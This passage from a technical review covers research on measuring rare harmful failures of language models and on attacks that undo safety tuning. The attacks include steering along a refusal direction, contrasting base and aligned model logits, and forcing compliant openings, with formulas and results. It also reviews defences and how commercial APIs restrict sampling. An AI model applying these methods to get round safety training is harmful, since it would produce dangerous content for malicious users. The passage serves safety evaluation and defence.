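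Amplified measurement is also less affected by the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies, a direct count in the invented case would overestimate the tuned model's failure rate by a factor of about 100. Extrapolating from $\alpha = 2$ with the same judge would overestimate it by a factor of 3.5, because most of the flags at $\alpha = 2$ are correct.

### Where the estimates go wrong

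Some estimates for complete functions were very far off, which the median errors don't show. The table lists five of the 12 targets. Coverage is the share of directly sampled failures that also appeared among the amplified ones. The last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal.

| Failure and checkpoint | Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
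|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption starting value, later | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption starting value, earlier | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Encryption key size, later | 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

When amplification reproduced nearly all the natural failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and extrapolation tended to overestimate. When it reproduced few of them, importance sampling was sometimes too high or too low by a factor of ten or more, while extrapolation was usually much closer. An auditor would not know what share of the natural failures had been reproduced. A wide gap between the two estimates is a warning, but they can agree closely and still both miss a kind of failure, because they rely on the same batch.

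Some of extrapolation's success at low coverage may be luck. The natural file-loading failures were the unhandled errors described earlier, not the unsafe function that amplification should bring back. If the estimate for step 8 mostly reflects that unsafe function, the 50,000 direct replies should have contained about four such failures, but they contained none. The estimate may have come close to the true total by overestimating one kind of failure and missing another, as in the invented case.

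The evidence is also narrow. Every test used Qwen3-8B, a fixed prompt and a short piece of code. The researchers chose the benchmark tasks by hand, favouring those that could fail in several ways. The accuracy figures cover only targets with at least five failures in the direct count. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for harmful conversation, where replies are longer and the judge is usually another language model.

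### Steering a model towards failure

Importance sampling can use an unsafe version of the target model instead of a base model. Angell and colleagues make one by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs. They record this activity for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and take the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction at every layer and token makes the model more likely to comply.

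Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but it also moves the model further from the target, which makes the importance weights more uneven. To reduce this problem, the team mixes the steered model's token probabilities with the target's and lets the unmodified target take over after the first few tokens. The team chooses the steering strength, the mixing proportions and when to switch using a labelled trial on a tenth of the requests.

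For the five models and 313 harmful requests in the repeated-sampling study, estimates from 1,000 steered replies generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It also worked for sycophancy and for invented facts in two of the models, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero, so it does not test the lowest estimates. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure rate at $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to check by direct sampling. The estimate may be that low only because steering did not produce the kind of failure the model is prone to.

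Steering needs the model's weights and examples of the behaviour to find a direction. ALE needs token probabilities from two checkpoints, and its direction comes from the fine-tune. Reichherzer and colleagues borrowed only the rule for choosing where to sample and applied it to their own line of models, so their results do not show which full method is better, but they suggest that steered models may produce some failures that reversing a fine-tune misses.

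### Measuring how far tuning lowered a failure

An estimated rate for each model turns a vague claim that tuning suppressed a failure into a number. In the benchmark tasks, the base model failed too often for a useful test, so Reichherzer and colleagues compared an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same security fine-tune, two or three training steps apart. The direct counts and ALE's extrapolations imply these reductions:

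| Failure | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Reduction, direct count | Reduction, ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 2.9% | 0.019% | 150-fold | 92-fold |
| Encryption key size | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80-fold | 52-fold |
| File loading | 0.43% | 0.010% | 43-fold | 73-fold |
| Encryption starting value | 0.39% | 0.012% | 33-fold | 125-fold |
| Signed-token check | 1.4% | 0.11% | 13-fold | 11-fold |

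ALE's figure is within a factor of two of the direct figure in four of the five tasks. In all five, the failure still occurred after the extra training, but less often. A tester who drew 1,000 replies from the later checkpoint would probably have seen no failures in four of the tasks and might have concluded that training had removed them.

Such a reduction applies to one prompt, and another wording may give a very different rate. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites drew harmful replies much sooner.

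Estimates for many prompts can be combined to predict the worst case among new ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose failure rate is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

This is the earlier formula for repeated tries, with new prompts in place of tries. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30 percent of their 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the prompts in the second group were rewordings of requests already used in the estimate. Predicting failures on unfamiliar requests would be a harder test.

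## What access these methods need and what defences change

A company that audits its own model has every checkpoint, so it can run any of these methods. Everyone else depends on what the company releases or lets customers see. Changing the sampling settings requires only an interface that accepts them, but contrasting two models requires much more access.

### What the contrast requires

Emulated disalignment requires probabilities from both the base and aligned models over a shared vocabulary, and the user must be able to make each model continue text generated by combining the two. These conditions are met when a developer publishes the weights of both models, since models from one family usually share a vocabulary. A commercial service normally offers only the aligned model, so its users cannot compute the contrast even if the interface shows some probabilities.

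Zhou and colleagues leave open whether access to only some of the log-probabilities would be enough. When they wrote, some commercial models showed the five highest at each step. Liu, Han and colleagues had steered GPT-3.5 with that much access, but on multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers were probably among the most likely tokens. After a harmful request, a well-aligned model's five most likely tokens may all begin a refusal, in which case the user could not calculate how strongly tuning had suppressed a compliant opening.

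A mismatch in vocabulary may be easier to get around. Any model can assign a log-probability to a complete passage, however it divides the text into tokens, so a program could compare two models over passages instead of single tokens. Zhou and colleagues suggested such a search but did not test it.

### What commercial interfaces still allow

Anthropic has withdrawn the sampling settings from many of its recent models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic's Ruby software kit marks top-p and top-k as deprecated because newer models do not accept them. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the restriction also applies to those two models. Both models also reject prefilling, so a user cannot write a compliant opening for the model's reply.

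AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists similar rules for using that model on Amazon's cloud service. Temperature must be 1, top-p must be at least 0.99, and top-k is unavailable. A top-p that high keeps at least 99 percent of the probability at each step, so rescaling can raise a remaining token's probability by at most about 1 percent of its value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less restricted. It evidently still accepts requests that change the sampling settings, since Anthropic's *Release notes* from late 2026 say that its text may lack the company's watermark in such cases.

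According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for a setting can depend on the model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenAI still documents an option to return log-probabilities, and a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* received some from GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, temperature, top-p and log-probabilities work only with reasoning turned off. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, fixes both temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6 on its own service.

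These notices describe the limits as compatibility issues and do not mention attacks. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Release Notes*, the company made a related change, lowering its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99, to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. Watermarking may be another motive, because many text watermarks slightly bias the choice of tokens.

The limits stop users from flattening the distribution or allowing more low-probability tokens, but users can still elicit a rare failure by sending the same request many times. The limits also make outside audits harder, since an auditor without log-probabilities has to count failures directly.

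### The dispute over open release

Zhou and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes a strong base model together with its aligned version gives malicious users what they need to make a more harmful model, and that an attack that requires no training is easy to share. They call on the field to reconsider open access even to safety-tuned models. This challenges Meta's argument, made when it released Llama 2, that open release, done safely, would be a net benefit to society.

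Reichherzer and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that anyone who can run the contrast already has the less safe model. Zhou and colleagues partly agree, describing base models as already good at producing harmful responses.

People who have the weights can also fine-tune them. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2 chat's refusals in only a few training steps. A fine-tuned model runs alone, whereas contrasting the base and aligned models requires running both for every token. With the contrast, however, an attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples and train on them.

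In the 2024 results, the released base model contributed more to the harmful rate than the released aligned model did for Llama-2, but less for Mistral. With Llama-2, switching from the aligned model to the base model under a malicious instruction added 19 points to the harmful rate, about twice as much as then adding the aligned model for contrast. With Mistral, whose aligned model was already easier to prompt into harmful replies, the switch added only 4 points, less than half of what the contrast added.

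Withholding the aligned model would be a poor remedy, because it would remove the last 9 or 10 points but leave the public with only the less safe model. Withholding the base model would do more for a family like Llama-2, but another base model, even another developer's, may share the vocabulary. Llama-1, for example, became more harmful when researchers subtracted Llama-2 chat from it. Users could still fine-tune the aligned model.

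The results also do not show that the contrast greatly extends what a determined attacker can do. It did better than direct training for harm over most of the range, but much worse with the safest models. The case against releasing both models therefore depends mainly on how many people would use a ready-made contrast but would not fine-tune a model themselves, which the experiments did not measure.

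### Training against disturbed internal activity

Latent adversarial training aims to make an aligned model safe under many sampling rules. During training, developers disturb the model's internal activity in ways that push it towards harmful answers, then adjust the weights so that it answers safely despite the disturbance. The model learns to answer safely in a range of internal states that could otherwise lead to harm, including states that no training prompt would produce.

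Lin and colleagues ran their jailbreak oracle search on a model hardened in this way. Under its default settings, they found no harmful response to any of the 128 requests. With top-k sampling at $k = 5$, they found harmful responses to three, or 2.34 percent, compared with more than 90 percent for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

The defence still worked under top-k sampling, so harmful openings must have dropped out of the top five or stopped leading to harmful answers. This result is good evidence that training can protect against a change in the truncation rule.

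The test found three successes in 128 requests, but the true share among similar requests could be as high as about 7 percent, and a longer search might have found more. The test did not include the same model before hardening, so some of the difference from Llama 3.1 may have causes other than hardening. It also did not include high temperatures.

### Using the contrast to protect a model

When Bach and colleagues used the contrast to make an aligned model safer, they gave each token that the base model favoured the score

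$$z_{\text{aligned}}(v) - s\,\big(z_{\text{base}}(v) - z_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big)$$

where $s$ sets the strength. On the line indexed by $\alpha$, this resembles moving past the aligned model at −1, away from the base model, except that the scores of the other tokens stay the same. The adjustment almost completely stopped the attack that supplies the first four tokens of the reply.

Most benchmark scores barely moved, but accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6 percent. The model's predictions on harmful requests also changed greatly, with a KL divergence from the base model of between 6 and 10 at each token, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 for the ordinary aligned model. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they could easily miss damage to longer replies.

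This protection works only if the person running the model applies it. Users of open weights can leave it out, and a commercial service would have to run two models for every reply. Bach and colleagues therefore trained a similar effect into the weights, a method they call targeted completion.

The model being trained imitates a "teacher" with the logits

$$1.2\, z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}$$

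This is the point $\alpha = -1.2$ on the line, slightly safer than the aligned model. In harmful contexts, a second part of the training objective shrinks the logits of the 100 tokens that the base model ranks highest. The training data were 330 harmful requests with answers and 5,000 mathematics problems, which help preserve the model's ordinary abilities. One pass through the data took about five minutes on a single GPU.

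The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the reply began with a harmful opening, and how often the model's replies were harmful after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Model | Harmful opening, before | Harmful opening, after | Reduction | Ordinary fine-tuning, before | Ordinary fine-tuning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 98% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
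| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 84% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 83% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 48% | 24.7% | 13.8% |

Scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 points. The benchmarks do not measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests more often.

These attacks used openings longer than the four tokens in the earlier experiment, so the results do not show whether training protects Llama 3.1 as well as the adjustment during sampling did. Qwen 2.5 still failed in nearly half of the attacks.

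The team also compared targeted completion on Llama-2 with the simpler defence from Qi and colleagues, which trains a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Harmful openings succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against targeted completion and 0.8 percent against the simpler defence. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained with either defence gave harmful answers at the same rate. At least on Llama-2, targeting the tokens the base model favours added little.

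The training also made Qwen 3 consider safety more often, raising the count from 145 of 384 replies to 231. Of the replies that considered safety, 136 were harmful before training and 35 were harmful afterwards. Reasoning about safety therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer, although it went with safer answers much more often after training.

### Answering harmlessly when refusal is blocked

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, and refusals tend to use a small set of familiar words. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a harmless answer about a related topic instead of refusing. For example, if asked how to steal from a museum, the model might explain how museums protect their collections.

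The training data pair two answers to each harmful request. Both begin with the same compliant opening, but one continues harmlessly and the other harmfully. With 100 requests and 34 openings, this gave 3,400 pairs. The model then learns by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the harmless answer, $y^{-}$ the harmful one, and $\lambda$ the weight of the last term. The first term resembles direct preference optimisation without the reference model. The last term makes the harmless answer more likely in its own right, as well as relative to the harmful one.

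The team tested the defence with an attack that interferes with token selection so that the model has difficulty refusing. An automatic judge scored replies to 520 harmful requests, with these harmful rates:

| Model | Ordinary sampling, before | Ordinary sampling, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
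| Mistral 7B | 36.2% | 0.4% | 94.7% | 13.1% |

The team tried the defence from Qi and colleagues on Llama-2, and the attack still succeeded 59.4 percent of the time. That defence trains a model to return to refusing, but the attack can block later refusals as well as the first. A harmless answer that begins compliantly gives the attack less to block.

The training method mattered a great deal. When the team trained Llama 3.2 on the same data with direct preference optimisation, the attack still succeeded 72.6 percent of the time. Direct preference optimisation only has to make the harmless answer more likely relative to the harmful one, so it may leave both unlikely, which could explain the difference. However, both runs used the same training configuration, and direct preference optimisation might have done better with settings tuned for it.

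Deflection training has some side effects even without an attack. Llama 3.2 used typical refusal wording in 85.6 percent of its replies to harmful requests, down from 95.8 percent before the training. Some users will therefore get a reply that appears to help but answers a different question, with no explanation. Scores on four general tests were broadly stable, but each test had only 100 questions, too few to rule out a small loss.

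### Whether the defences reach the contrast

None of these three training methods has a published test against emulated disalignment. Zhou and colleagues leave defences to future work, suggesting more robust alignment methods for open models. Any method that changes only the aligned model can at best remove the additional harm that comes from the contrast, because the user can still sample from the base model alone.

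It might even increase that harm. Suppose that, after a compliant opening, the base model continues harmfully 80 percent of the time and an ordinary aligned model 70 percent. At $\alpha = 1$, the reversed model then continues harmfully with probability

$$\frac{0.8^2/0.7}{0.8^2/0.7 + 0.2^2/0.3} \approx 0.87$$

If deflection training lowers the aligned model's figure to 5 percent, the same formula gives 99.7 percent. Safety training that affects later parts of the reply gives the contrast more to reverse in those parts. Targeted completion has the same weakness because it is designed to widen the gap between the aligned and base models.

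Stronger training can also weaken the reversal, as it seemed to with the safest models in the 2024 series. Hardening a model could therefore make its reversed version either more or less harmful. Researchers could test this by subtracting the ordinary and hardened versions separately from the same base model and comparing the results over a range of $\alpha$.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues (2025) do, differs because it changes the base model itself. Suppose a dangerous answer depends on five technical details, and an unfiltered base model gets each one right half the time, so it gets all five right about 3 percent of the time. If filtering lowers the chance for each detail to one in 1,000, the chance of getting all five right falls to $10^{-15}$. Contrasting the base and aligned models changes the relative probabilities of tokens only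 where tuning changed them. If tuning did not change the probabilities of these details, reversing it does not restore the missing knowledge, and neither does a different temperature or truncation rule.

Filtering protects only against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can write hateful text without such knowledge, and at least some of the harmful replies in the 2024 experiments were hateful text. A user may also be able to supply the missing facts in the prompt. Because filtering has to happen before pretraining, it doesn't affect the unfiltered base models people have already downloaded.
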